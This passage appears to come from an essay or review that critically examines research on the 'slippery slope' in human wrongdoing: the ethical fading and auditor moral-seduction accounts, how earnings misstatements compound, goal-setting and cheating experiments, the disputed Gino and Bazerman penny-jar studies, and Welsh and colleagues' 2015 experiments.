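*Ethical Fading* (2004), by the business ethics researchers Tenbrunsel and Messick, describes a mechanism that does produce growth. The paper is about how people deceive themselves until they no longer see the ethical side of a decision. Euphemisms help them do this, and so does what Tenbrunsel and Messick call the slippery slope of decision-making, which has two parts. The first is numbing through repetition, which is close to habituation. The second is *induction*, in which people judge what they are about to do against what they did last time. If the last act was acceptable and the new one is almost the same, they conclude that the new one must be acceptable too.

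The name comes from mathematics. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for the number 1, and that if it holds for one whole number, it also holds for the next. It therefore holds for every whole number from 1 up. The second part fails in ethics. As with the expense claims that rise in $20 steps, each comparison looks reasonable because it leaves out all the earlier ones.

Two remarks that Prentice collected show the difference between numbing and comparison. An officer involved in the Enron scandal recalled, "You did it once, it smelled bad," and said that when a colleague did it again, it no longer smelled bad. This is numbing, because the act was the same. A soldier at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq described being shocked by the mistreatment of prisoners, then seeing something worse the next day and thinking that the day before had not been so bad. This is comparison, but the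 new act made the old one look milder, which is the reverse of induction. Both speakers were explaining themselves after the scandals became public.

In 2004, induction was a plausible but untested idea. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, used it to predict how watchdogs would judge other people's estimates of money in a jar. They pointed out that the earlier work on routinization offered no empirical evidence for such processes.

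### An auditor's four years

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of its investors, but the company pays them and can replace them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued that most auditors who give in to this pressure do so without noticing. They called the process *moral seduction* and illustrated it with an imaginary auditor. In the first year, the auditor lets the client keep an accounting practice that is just about permissible. In the second year, the client goes slightly beyond what is permissible, and the auditor doesn't object, partly to justify the first decision. In the third year, the accounts plainly break the rules, but objecting would mean admitting to two years of mistakes, so the auditor approves them and hopes the client will fix the problem. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are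 both covering up what they did in earlier years.

This auditor continues more out of commitment than because of numbness or a shifted benchmark, since each approval is another decision to defend. Moore and colleagues add that speaking up brings a certain and immediate loss of income and standing, while silence brings only a chance of a larger penalty later, and people often gamble to avoid a sure loss. The auditor could therefore feel worse every year and still continue. But by the fourth year the auditor is knowingly taking part in a cover-up, so unconscious bias can explain only the early approvals.

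Moore and colleagues present this sequence as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. They support it with laboratory research on biased judgment, not with records of auditors who took these steps. If the hypothesis is right, changing audit firms regularly should interrupt the sequence, because a new auditor has no earlier approvals to protect. Moore and colleagues recommend requiring such changes, and they cite several studies in which audits got worse as the relationship with the client lengthened. But James Myers, Linda Myers and Thomas Omer found in 2003 that longer relationships went with fewer extreme accounting adjustments, which suggests better audits. New auditors know less about the client, and that may outweigh any gain in independence.

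### When this year's earnings come from next year

Some escalation follows from arithmetic. Suppose a hypothetical company actually earns 100 every year, but investors expect 105 in year one and 5 percent growth each year after that. To reach 105, managers record 5 of next January's sales in December. Those sales can't count again in year two, when the target rises to 110.25. The managers then have to find 15.25, which is 10.25 to close the new gap and 5 to replace the sales they have already used.

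If M(t) is the misstatement needed in year t, and M(0) is zero, then

M(t) = target(t) − 100 + M(t−1)

| Year | Target | Gap to true earnings | Repayment of last year's borrowing | Misstatement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 110.25 | 10.25 | 5.00 | 15.25 |
| 3 | 115.76 | 15.76 | 15.25 | 31.01 |
| 4 | 121.55 | 21.55 | 31.01 | 52.56 |

By year four the managers are borrowing more than ten times as much from the following year as in year one, though the business is no worse. They may be as uneasy about it as they were at the start. In year six they would need to borrow 114 from a year that will earn only 100, so recording real sales early is no longer enough and they have to invent some.

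The misstatement grows because the target rises and because the managers have to repay what they borrowed the year before. Even if the target stayed at 105, the repayments would raise the misstatement to 10, 15 and 20. If real earnings fell short by 5 in a single year and matched the target after that, the managers would still have to misstate 5 every year until the company beat a target by 5 and they could quietly repay the debt. Many of them presumably hope for this when they start.

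The managers could stop in any year by reporting what is left after the repayment, but the shortfall they would have to announce grows every year, which gives them more reason to continue. In year one they would miss the target by 5. In year four they would report 68.99 against a target of 121.55, a shortfall of 52.56. The last column of the table shows the shortfall for each year. A Ponzi scheme like Madoff's has a similar problem, since a fund that falsely reports returns of 10 percent a year appears to owe its clients twice as much after a little over seven years, even if they add no money.

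### How real misstatements grew

Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, looked for this pattern in 49 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of misstating their accounts. They classed 13 of the cases as fraud, because the SEC named personal gain as the main motive and made at least one executive give up money. They called the other 36 "misreporting". Most of those companies were trying to meet a budget or Wall Street analysts' forecasts.

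Schrand and Zechman argue that the first misstatement in the misreporting cases came from optimism. An executive may have made an honest but overly hopeful estimate, or may have knowingly exaggerated a little, believing that next year's profits would cover it. When the profits didn't come, the executive had to admit the overstatement or make a larger one. If the first step was an honest mistake, the sequence did not begin with a violation, and the later lies can be explained without assuming a weakened conscience.

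Schrand and Zechman's evidence that the executives were optimistic is indirect. In the first year of misstatement, true earnings fell by 38 percent at the median misreporting company and by 31 percent at similar companies that the SEC had not accused. That difference could easily be due to chance. Schrand and Zechman infer that executives at the misreporting companies were more hopeful than their peers, not unluckier, and add that these companies were hiring staff while their performance declined. But the earnings figures would look the same if the executives had been no more hopeful than their peers and less honest.

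The misstatements grew by a median of 18 percent from the first year to the second, among 21 companies, and 26 percent from the second to the third, among the nine that still provided data. These amounts are corrections to each year's profit, so they correspond to the gap column in the table above, not the last column. The gap in the illustration grows much faster, by 105 percent and then 54 percent, probably partly because many real companies began with a large shortfall to hide. A first misstatement that hides the loss of a third of the year's earnings leaves less room for rapid growth than one that adds 5 percent. The pressure could still be strong when growth was slower, because even a constant yearly overstatement requires more borrowing each year if managers have to repay the previous year's.

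In the fraud cases, by contrast, the median company's true earnings collapsed in the first year, then nearly stopped falling and later improved, yet the companies continued to misstate. Schrand and Zechman take this as a sign that the executives intended to deceive from the start. But the executives may instead have been unable to stop, because a recovery lets managers stop only if it is large enough to make up for the earnings they have already overstated. Schrand and Zechman also write that the misstatements in the fraud cases did not show a rising pattern, but their figures give median increases of 71 percent among six companies and 23 percent among four. These samples are too small to firmly support either description.

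The evidence that overconfident executives are more likely to start down this path is mixed. Accused executives did not differ reliably from their peers in education or gender. In a separate sample of 92 hardware and software companies, eight of which the SEC accused, higher overconfidence scores were associated with accusations. The scores were based on how much more the chief executive earned than the next-highest-paid colleague, and one version also included the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report. Photograph size was not a reliable predictor by itself.

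The SEC had caught all 49 companies in the main sample. It would probably never have noticed a company that exaggerated once, recovered and made up the difference, and a misstatement that keeps growing is presumably easier to notice than one that stays small.

### Targets that respond to false reports

The target in the illustration rises whatever the managers do, but in many organizations it depends on last year's report, so a false report makes the next target harder. Something like this may have happened at the Veterans Health Administration, the US agency that runs hospitals for former soldiers. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the agency had shortened its goal for waiting times from 30 days to 14 because performance had improved in previous years, and that its figures on waiting times were unreliable. If part of the improvement was false, staff had helped to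 create a goal that was harder to meet honestly. In 2014 a scandal broke over what *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) describes as a fake waiting list that met the goal. Inspectors checked 226 patients at the Phoenix hospital and found that they had waited 115 days on average, while the official data showed 24.

A high target can by itself encourage lying. In 2004 Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma reported an experiment in which people made words from scrambled letters and scored their own work. Those who missed a specific goal overstated their results more often than people told to do their best, especially when they missed it narrowly.

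Employees usually get one goal after another, so *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (Welsh and Ordóñez, 2014) tested sequences of goals in the laboratory. It compared five arrangements over several rounds: consistently high goals, consistently low goals, rising goals, falling goals, and an instruction to do one's best. According to the Quartz article *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, the participants were 159 undergraduates working for money, or about 32 per group if they were split evenly. High goals led more participants to cheat, and the effect grew stronger with more high goals in a row. Starting with a high goal led to more cheating even when later goals were lower.

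This last result matters for the slippery slope because it shows that repeated goals can cause trouble even when targets do not rise. The researchers also chose which sequence of goals each person faced, which they could not have done in a study of companies. More people cheated, but the experiment does not establish that individual lies became larger.

The number of students who have ever cheated could grow even if no student became more likely to cheat. If each student has a 10 percent chance of cheating whenever they face a high goal, regardless of what they did before, about 10 percent will have cheated after one goal and about 41 percent after five. Comparing sequences of goals therefore requires measuring cheating within each round, not only counting who has ever cheated.

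### Fatigue and its rivals

Welsh and Ordóñez explained their result by *ego depletion*, the idea that effort uses up a limited supply of self-control. In the best-known experiment on it, Roy Baumeister and colleagues in 1998 asked hungry students to eat radishes while leaving a bowl of chocolates alone. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who had been allowed the chocolates lasted about 19. On this view, a series of hard goals wears people out until they no longer resist the temptation to cheat. In Welsh and Ordóñez's data, depletion statistically accounted for part of the link between the sequence of goals and cheating.

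Later replications weakened this explanation considerably. In 2016 a team led by Martin Hagger ran a standard depletion experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues tested 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, using procedures that supporters of the theory had helped to choose. They found an effect of 0.06, again not reliably different from zero. A third project, by Junhua Dang and colleagues in 12 laboratories, did find an effect, but it was only about 0.10. If effortful tasks reduce self-control this little, they are unlikely to explain a large rise in cheating.

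The replications used short tasks and measured outcomes such as reaction times and errors, so they do not refute the finding that repeated high goals led to more cheating. Hours of real work may also tire people in ways that a few minutes at a computer do not. But the replications do remove the main reason for trusting the depletion explanation before seeing the experiment's results. The statistical link to depletion within the experiment can't replace that reason, because researchers assigned the goals but not the depletion. Students who found the task difficult would have felt more drained and missed more goals, and missing a goal gives a person a reason to cheat whether or not they are tired.

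Fatigue also predicts different behavior from habituation and a shifted reference point. If people cheat because they are tired, they should cheat less after a night's sleep. Habituation may partly wear off during a break, but a reference point set by yesterday's lie should remain. Fatigue should also affect people who have never cheated. Five sequences of goals cannot separate all these explanations. To test for fatigue, researchers could give participants several rounds of hard goals while checking every answer, then stop checking in the final round. More cheating than in a group with easy goals would suggest fatigue, or perhaps resentment, since nobody would have an earlier lie to get used to or compare with. To separate habituation from a shifted reference point, researchers would have to permit lying in the early rounds and compare identical lies with growing ones.

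Welsh and Ordóñez soon broadened their account. In his dissertation, Welsh (2014) extended the depletion model to goal commitment. In *Immoral goals*, Ordóñez and Welsh (2015) listed depletion as only one of four possible routes from goals to cheating, alongside lower moral awareness, greater moral disengagement and more willingness to take risks. Welsh, Baer and colleagues (2020) developed the moral disengagement route in *Motivated to disengage*. They proposed that people committed to a high goal change their moral reasoning so they can reach it, which they can do while well rested and on the first attempt.

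The kind of goal also seems to matter. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, compared goals for results with goals for learning, such as finding a better way to do a task. Difficult goals for results increased unethical behavior, while learning goals reduced it without reducing performance. Fatigue doesn't obviously explain that difference, since learning can be hard work too. A simpler possibility is that lying about a number can help a person meet a target but does little to help them learn.

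## 2009 to 2025: whether observers overlook wrongdoing that grows slowly

According to the observer claim, an auditor will accept a slowly growing fraud more readily than a sudden one. Gino and Bazerman were the first to test this experimentally, in four studies published in 2009. In 2025 Bazerman wrote that he no longer stood by the results. The design is still worth examining because it shows how hard it is to tell whether an observer fails to notice wrongdoing or notices it and goes along with it.

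### Pennies in a jar

In Study 1, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. For 16 rounds they estimated how much money the jar held. For the next 16 they acted as approvers. An estimate appeared below each photograph, and they could either reject it or sign an on-screen statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount. They knew that estimators earned more from a high estimate if the approver accepted it, so an inflated number could be an attempt to cheat.

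In these later rounds the jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14 in round 11. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From round 11 to round 16 both groups judged the same estimates. Gino and Bazerman expected the group that saw the gradual rise to approve more of them. They based this partly on the "induction" idea, that people judge each act against the last one, and partly on the psychologist Daniel Simons's finding that people often miss gradual changes in plain view.

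In the first study, the gradual group approved 52 percent of the $14 estimates and the abrupt group approved 24 percent. Out of six possible approvals, the averages were 3.11 and 1.45 per person. The difference was 0.86 standard deviations, and few effects in social psychology are that large. The later studies changed the task or the payment, and the gradual group approved more in each one.

| Study | People | What a participant gained by approving an inflated estimate | Gradual | Abrupt |
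|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of the estimate, with a risk of a $5 penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | The same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, paid by results | 73 | The same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, flat fee | 75 | Nothing | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Nothing, and rejecting it earned $1 | 19% | 3% |

In Study 1, the abrupt group's approval rate rose from 3 percent in round 11 to 37 percent in round 16. Gino and Bazerman suggested that these participants either got used to the inflated estimates or began to doubt their own judgment. If so, people can come to accept a large exaggeration through repetition, without a gradual increase. In the gradual group, approval was only 26 percent in round 11 but 61 percent in round 12, although round 11 was just another 40-cent step for this group. The same dip appears in Studies 2 and 3. Perhaps that round's photograph seemed to show fewer coins,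 which would have lowered approval in both groups.

### What a signature was worth

The payment rule was meant to put participants in an auditor's position, with something to gain from leniency and something to lose if a check exposed it. An approver earned 4 percent of every estimate they accepted and nothing for a rejection. One time in ten, the computer checked the estimate and charged the approver $5 if it was more than 10 percent off. For someone who could see exactly what the jar held, the average value of each choice was:

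- approve an accurate $10: 0.04 × $10 = $0.40
- approve an inflated $14: 0.04 × $14 − 0.10 × $5 = $0.56 − $0.50 = $0.06
- reject either one: $0

Knowingly approving an estimate of $14 gained about 6 cents on average but carried a one-in-ten chance of losing several dollars. Anyone who disliked risk even slightly would have rejected it. The $5 penalty also didn't depend on the size of the exaggeration, so a big one was a better bet than a moderate one. Approval broke even on average at an estimate of $12.50. In round 4 the gradual group saw an estimate of $11.21, already 12 percent too high, and approving it lost 5 cents on average.

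These calculations change for a participant who isn't sure what the jar holds. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an estimate of $14 is close enough can expect 31 cents from approving it. A modest change in what people believed about the jar could therefore turn approval from a poor gamble into an attractive one, with no change in their ethical standards.

The gradual group may have approved more estimates in round 11 because its members knew less about the jar. Before that round, the abrupt group had seen ten accurate estimates, which gave its members good practice in recognizing $10 in pennies. The gradual group had seen only three estimates within 10 percent of the truth, followed by seven that were too high. The study could have tested this explanation by showing a third group the gradual group's estimates in random order before round 11. If that group had approved just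 as many $14 estimates, the slow rise would not have been the cause.

Approvers also took part in the wrongdoing, since Gino and Bazerman counted signing for an exaggerated estimate as unethical. The gradual group had seven chances to do so before round 11, while the abrupt group had none. A participant who had already signed several false statements might have signed the next one out of habit, or to avoid admitting that the earlier ones were wrong. Either motive would support the repetition claim, which concerns the approver's own conduct, rather than the observer claim.

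### Failing to notice or going along

Study 2 tested whether the gradual rise had changed how much money people thought the jar held. Participants approved or rejected estimates for 12 rounds and then made their own for four, earning money only if they came within 10 percent of the true amount. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's averaged $10.23, while the jar still held about $10.

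If the figures are right, many participants in the gradual group really had come to see more money in the jar than it held. Gino and Bazerman considered whether the group had instead learned that it could get away with high numbers. But an estimate above about $11 earned nothing in these rounds, so people who knew the jar held $10 had no reason to write $11.14.

This shift is too small to explain most of the approvals. An estimate of $14 is within 10 percent of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.73. If the participants' estimates followed a bell curve with the reported spread, about 11 percent of the gradual group and almost nobody in the abrupt group thought the jar held $12.73 or more. Moments earlier, in round 12, 59 percent of the gradual group and 16 percent of the abrupt group had approved $14. Most of the approvers apparently either doubted their own estimate or approved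 a number they thought was too high.

In Study 3, half of the 148 participants received a flat fee, so they gained nothing by approving an inflated estimate. They approved less often than those whose pay depended on results, but the gradual group still approved more than the abrupt one. Study 4 paid participants $1 each time they correctly judged whether an estimate was within 10 percent of the truth. This is the paper's purest test of noticing, because nobody had a financial reason to knowingly approve a false number. The gradual group approved 19 percent of the time and the abrupt group 3 percent; in the last round, about 8 of 32 people in the gradual group approved, compared with about 2 of 33 in the abrupt group. Gino and Bazerman's statistical test treated all 390 decisions as if 390 different people had made them. Counting each person once, the difference calculated from their published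 figures falls from 5.2 standard errors to about 2.7, which is weaker evidence for the same effect.

Study 3 also included two measures that Gino and Bazerman took as signs of an unconscious process. The gradual group took 5.6 seconds on average to decide, and the abrupt group took 7.4. Participants also completed 12 word fragments, such as "F R _ _ _", which could become "fraud" or something harmless like "fruit". The gradual group averaged 0.96 words related to unethical behavior, and the abrupt group averaged 1.34. These results fit the idea that a gradual rise brings cheating to mind less often, but they don't show that people were unaware of the exaggeration. A sudden jump from $10 to $14 could slow people down whether or not they saw a moral issue in it, and people who had been approving inflated estimates for several rounds might decide faster through practice.

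Gino and Bazerman acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish people who failed to see the exaggeration from people who saw it but didn't consider it unethical. They had asked 36 other people to rate the estimates, and these raters tended to judge an estimate less ethical the more inaccurate it seemed (a correlation of .43). But the correlation doesn't show that people typically found a $14 estimate unethical. The raters had also heard that the estimators earned money for accuracy, while the estimators in the main experiment earned more by giving high estimates.

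The chi-square statistic reported for Study 2 can't be right. The test compares approval rates of 43 and 12 percent, and the paper gives a result of 24.10 from 200 observations. But 74 people judging two estimates each make 148 observations, for which the same percentages give about 17.8. Somebody probably entered the percentages as counts, since 43 approvals out of 100 and 12 out of 100 would produce exactly the printed value. The corrected result would still be statistically significant, so the study's conclusion doesn't change. The numbers of observations given for Studies 3 and 4 are consistent with their samples.

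### A failed replication and no data

On February 25, 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. He had taken part in a direct replication of "a representative study in this paper", and it had not confirmed the original results. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from.

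Bazerman was probably referring to *Replication of Gino and Bazerman (2009, Study 1)*, by Fong and colleagues, which is listed under 2025 in FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s*, part of a database of replication attempts. Neither his statement nor the database entry gives a sample size or approval rates, so it is unclear whether the effect vanished or only shrank. Still, a failed replication is evidence against an effect as large as the original. If the true difference were 0.86 standard deviations, a replication with only 76 people would detect it about 96 percent of the time. A study of that size could easily miss a much smaller effect.

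Bazerman, the only co-author, stated on Many Co-Authors that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies. "Involved" is defined broadly there and includes managing a research assistant or receiving the data from someone else. Bazerman had never had the raw data himself, and he reported that no data were available to reproduce the results of any of the four studies. Without the data, other researchers can't trace the error in Study 2 or find out why approval dipped in round 11.

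Gino's other work had come under investigation by then. In 2021 Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, took concerns about four studies to Harvard Business School, where she was a professor. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), they began to publish what they described as evidence of fraud in four of her papers. Harvard's investigation concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers, according to The Atlantic's *The Fraudulent Science of Success* (2025). Harvard placed her on leave in June 2023 and asked for the papers to be retracted. In 2025 she became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). Gino has denied wrongdoing throughout and sued the university.

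The penny-jar paper was not one of the four, and neither Bazerman's statement nor the failed replication shows that anybody falsified its data. Honest results fail to replicate for many reasons, including chance, differences between samples and choices researchers make while analyzing the numbers. Without the data, nobody can say which reason applies. But the replication failed, no data survive to check, and a co-author has withdrawn his support, so the four studies are no longer good evidence for the observer claim.

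In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (2020), professional auditors evaluated financial executives' decisions about whether to misreport earnings, in cases with and without a slippery slope. The slippery slope made no difference to the auditors' reactions. They estimated a higher fraud risk when the chief financial officer set a bad tone by treating employees unkindly and being aggressive about earnings. This counts somewhat against the claim that observers react more mildly to misconduct that has built up slowly. But auditors in an experiment about misreporting may be more alert than auditors who have worked with a friendly client for years, and a single null result can also come from too small a sample.

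### Expecting worse to follow

People who do notice a small wrong often expect a larger one to follow. In four experiments by Anderson and colleagues, participants read about somebody's misconduct and predicted that person's behavior.

In the first, 254 people read about a man who finds another car parked too close to his own. In one version he punches a hole in its tires with a screwdriver, and in the other he is just as angry but drives away. Participants then rated, on nine-point scales, how badly he was likely to behave in the future and to have behaved in the past. They rated the tire-puncher about 0.3 points worse in the future than in the past, and saw no change in the man who drove away. Their ratings of the two men's pasts differed far more, at about 6 for the tire-puncher and 2.2 for the other man. Participants mainly took the act as a sign of what the tire-puncher had been like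 all along, and expected him to get only slightly worse.

The second experiment involved a student who writes notes on his palm for an exam. In one version he cheats with them, and in another his sweat smudges the ink so badly that he can't. Participants expected both students to behave worse in the following year than in the year before, so intending to cheat was apparently enough to suggest a decline. When they rated specific acts such as plagiarism, they expected a larger change in the student who cheated (from 4.69 to 5.94) than in the one who only tried (from 4.16 to 4.92). On broader questions about his character and conduct, success made no reliable difference.

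Anderson and colleagues then tested whether people expect the wrongs to become more severe or only more likely. In the third experiment, 393 people read about Paige, who notices money in a sleeping bus passenger's purse and, in one version, steals it. Participants rated how likely she was to steal again one week and one year later.

| Rating of Paige after the theft (1 to 9) | One week later | One year later |
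|---|---|---|
| Likely to steal up to $50 | 5.76 | 6.43 |
| Likely to steal $50 to $300 | 4.97 | 5.84 |
| Likely to steal more than $300 | 4.22 | 5.06 |
| Guilt and shame if she steals again | 5.08 | 4.17 |

Participants rated all three kinds of theft as more likely by similar amounts, and they rated a small theft as the most likely both times. So they expected more stealing, but the ratings do not clearly show that they expected escalation. In the fourth experiment, 807 people chose among five predictions for someone who had done something like a minor theft: few or no further wrongs, or further wrongs of the same, rising, falling or random severity. When the person felt no regret, the most common choice was rising severity. Adding that the person had been caught and punished did not reliably change the predictions, but adding that the person felt guilt and regret changed them a great deal,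 making few or no further wrongs the most common choice.

Participants thus seem to hold an informal version of the habituation theory. But the people they judged were invented, so there was no later behavior to check.

Anderson and colleagues told their participants plainly that someone had punctured a tire or stolen money, whereas the observer claim is about people who have to recognize the wrongdoing for themselves. These results therefore neither contradict the observer claim nor replace the evidence it has lost. An auditor might believe that small frauds lead to large ones and still miss a fraud that grows a little each year, because the belief helps only once the auditor has recognized the first small fraud. Similarly, a participant in the penny-jar task who saw an estimate of $11.21 for a jar holding $10 may have thought it looked about right.

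## 2015: cheating after a gradual or an abrupt increase in temptation

In 2015 David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez, Deirdre Snyder and Michael Christian published *The Slippery Slope*, which reports four experiments on people who could cheat for their own gain. It is still the main direct test of the path claim for a person's own conduct. The temptation to cheat rose gradually for some people and abruptly for others, and people cheated more at the final level if they had reached it gradually. Welsh and colleagues attributed this to moral disengagement. In their account, a small lie is easy to excuse, and excusing it makes a slightly larger one easier to excuse.

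### Paying oneself from an envelope

In Study 1, 73 college students worked through three rounds of number puzzles called matrices. Each matrix is a grid of numbers, and the participant has to find the two that add up to exactly 10, such as 3.81 and 6.19. After each round, participants checked their work against an answer sheet and took their own pay in cash from an envelope. Ou, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *勿以恶小而为之*, the Chinese journal version of their review, explain that participants threw away the worksheet and handed in only a sheet with their score, so they thought nobody could compare the two.

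Each student's worksheet and score sheet carried the same code number, and the researchers matched them after the students had left. A student who solved eight matrices but reported eleven had taken money for three unsolved ones. The codes let Welsh and colleagues see who had lied and by how much, whereas many experiments with this task can compare only the average scores of groups.

The study had a third group alongside the usual two, which earned the full rate from the start.

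| Group | Pay per matrix, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Earlier rounds in which cheating paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 | 2 |
| Abrupt | $0 | $0 | $2.50 | 0 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 2 |

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the gradual group cheated at double the rate of the other groups. The difference is large, but each group had only about 24 people. If, to use invented figures, 60 percent of the gradual group and 30 percent of the abrupt group cheated in round 3, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 57 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

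### Did the gradual group just have more practice?

The constant group had as many earlier chances to cheat as the gradual group, and at higher stakes, but cheated only about half as much, so practice alone does not explain the result of Study 1.

The constant group may instead have cheated less in round 3 because its members felt they had already taken enough. A student who overclaimed two matrices in each of the first two rounds would start round 3 with $10 of unearned money in the constant group, but only $2.50 in the gradual group. This is a serious possibility, because in the die-rolling experiment by Wu and colleagues, lying rose and then fell when every round counted towards the total. But the abrupt group also cheated less than the gradual group, and it had gained nothing from cheating before round 3. A skeptic therefore needs two explanations, that the constant group had taken enough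 and that the abrupt group lacked practice, while the gradual increase in temptation accounts for both gaps. This somewhat favors Welsh and colleagues' interpretation, although with groups this small, chance could explain much of either gap.

Adding a group paid $1.00, then $0.25, then $2.50 would have better isolated the effect of a steady increase. That group would have had as many earlier chances to cheat as the gradual group, for the same sums, but without the steady increase.

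Rising pay also makes the same lie more serious. A student in the gradual group who overclaims three matrices in every round takes $0.75, then $3.00, then $7.50. Measured in money, the violation becomes ten times as severe, although the student is no bolder than before. A rising sum within the gradual group would therefore not by itself show that anyone had become more willing to cheat. Comparing the two groups in round 3 avoids this problem because everyone earns the same rate in that round.

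In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*, Christian said that the four studies used three different tasks. Studies 3 and 4 shared one, so Study 2 had its own. Study 2's task may have been the mental arithmetic test with the space bar, although Ou and colleagues do not say which experiment used it. People cheat on that test by not pressing the bar, so it is hard to tell whether someone cheated or just forgot to press it.

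### Which side has more dots?

Studies 3 and 4 used the *dots task*, in which people earn more for naming one side of a screen, even when the other side has more dots. Reeck and Ariely (2025) describe a standard version in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*. A box containing 20 scattered dots and a diagonal line appears for one second, and the participant says whether the left or the right side has more dots. The experimenter pays 0.5 cents for "left" and 5 cents for "right", whether or not the answer is correct. To make the difference in pay seem reasonable, the experimenter says that most people find the dots on the left easier to judge.

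The honest answer pays more when the right side has more dots, but it costs the participant 4.5 cents when the left side does. In a check on the instructions, all 29 people agreed that the task was to identify the side with more dots, and they rated choosing the higher-paying side instead as very dishonest.

Unlike an overclaimed matrix, a single wrong answer in this task doesn't prove cheating, because anyone can misjudge dots they saw for a second. Researchers instead check whether a person's errors favor the answer that pays more. In one experiment that Reeck and Ariely report, 36 students wrongly answered "right" in 9 percent of the rounds with more dots on the left when no money was involved, and in 51 percent when "right" paid ten times as much as "left". Most of that increase was presumably deliberate. But the same students' "right" answers also rose from 45 to 81 percent in rounds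 with equal numbers of dots on both sides. Those rounds had no correct answer, so part of the overall bias towards the better-paid answer may come from students guessing in their own favor or seeing what they hoped to see.

In Study 3, 92 people completed 50 rounds of a version of this task. Rounds in which a lie would earn more money became more and more common for people in the gradual condition, while people in the abrupt condition had none until the last five rounds. Welsh and colleagues found that the gradual group cheated more in those five rounds. In the 2025 re-analysis, 12 of the 46 people in the gradual condition gave the better-paid answer in all five, compared with 3 of the 46 in the abrupt condition.

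The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from about 5 to 34 percentage points. Welsh and colleagues measured the amount of cheating. Lying in all five rounds is a stricter standard, and about three quarters of the gradual group did not do so.

In Study 3, unlike in Study 1, "gradual" meant that the number of chances to lie increased, while each lie apparently stayed equally small. The two groups therefore differed in how often they had been tempted before the final test. Because that test consisted of five small lies in a row, Study 3 provides only indirect evidence about escalation.

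The extra chances to lie are also harder to rule out as an explanation in Study 3, because it compared only a gradual and an abrupt condition and had no equivalent of the constant group in Study 1. People in the gradual condition had many chances to lie before round 46, while people in the abrupt condition had none. Someone in the abrupt condition might need two rounds to notice that honesty had started to cost money, and then lie in the remaining three of the five rounds. The same person in the gradual condition would have noticed long before and might lie in all five. Such a delay would produce a large gap between equally dishonest groups, although clear instructions about pay should shorten the delay.

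Study 3 could have tested this with a third group that had as many early chances to cheat as the gradual group, but spread evenly over the first 45 rounds. If that group had cheated as much as the gradual group in the last five rounds, the number of chances would be the more likely cause. Without that comparison, the study fits the repetition claim about as well as the path claim.

### Asking people how they excuse it

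To find out why the gradual condition led to more cheating, Welsh and colleagues interrupted Study 3 just before the last five rounds and measured moral disengagement. They adapted four statements from a general questionnaire so that each was an excuse for choosing the wrong side. One was "Selecting the side with fewer dots is okay as long as you tried." The other excuses were having a good reason for the wrong choice, the gross ways people misrepresent themselves by comparison, and how fast the dots disappeared. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was 0.72, which is acceptable for such a short scale).

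The statements are specific to the task, which is an advantage over asking people about their morals in general. But an honest person could agree with some of them. Someone who tried hard and often misjudged the dots might sincerely think that people who choose the wrong side deserve no blame. Agreement therefore measures both excuses for lying and beliefs about how hard the task is.

People in the gradual condition agreed with the statements more, and people who agreed more went on to cheat more. Welsh and colleagues combined the two findings in a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable. It multiplies two numbers:

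indirect effect = a × b

The indirect effect is a × b, where a is how much the gradual condition raises disengagement and b is how much more cheating is associated with each extra point of disengagement among people in the same condition. Suppose the gradual condition raises disengagement by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and each point is associated with 0.8 more lies in the last five rounds. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 lies. If the gradual group told one more lie per person than the abrupt group in those rounds, disengagement would seem to account for 40 percent of the difference.

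Researchers randomly assigned participants to the gradual condition, but they did not assign agreement with the excuses. So b, the link between agreement and cheating, is only a correlation, unlike a, the effect of the gradual condition on agreement. Mulder and van Dijk (2020) point out in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* that people inclined to cheat may also be more inclined to rationalize. In that case, b could be 0.8 even if changing someone's mind about the excuses would not change their behavior.

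The timing of the questions is a further problem. By the time they appeared, people in the gradual condition could have told many lies, while people in the abrupt condition had not yet had a reason to tell any. Those who had lied may have agreed with the excuses because they had already cheated. Their agreement would then predict later cheating simply because people who have been lying tend to carry on, and the analysis would still show an indirect effect. The analysis was a real test, since finding no link between disengagement and cheating would have counted against the researchers' explanation. But the link it found doesn't show that the excuses caused the lies.

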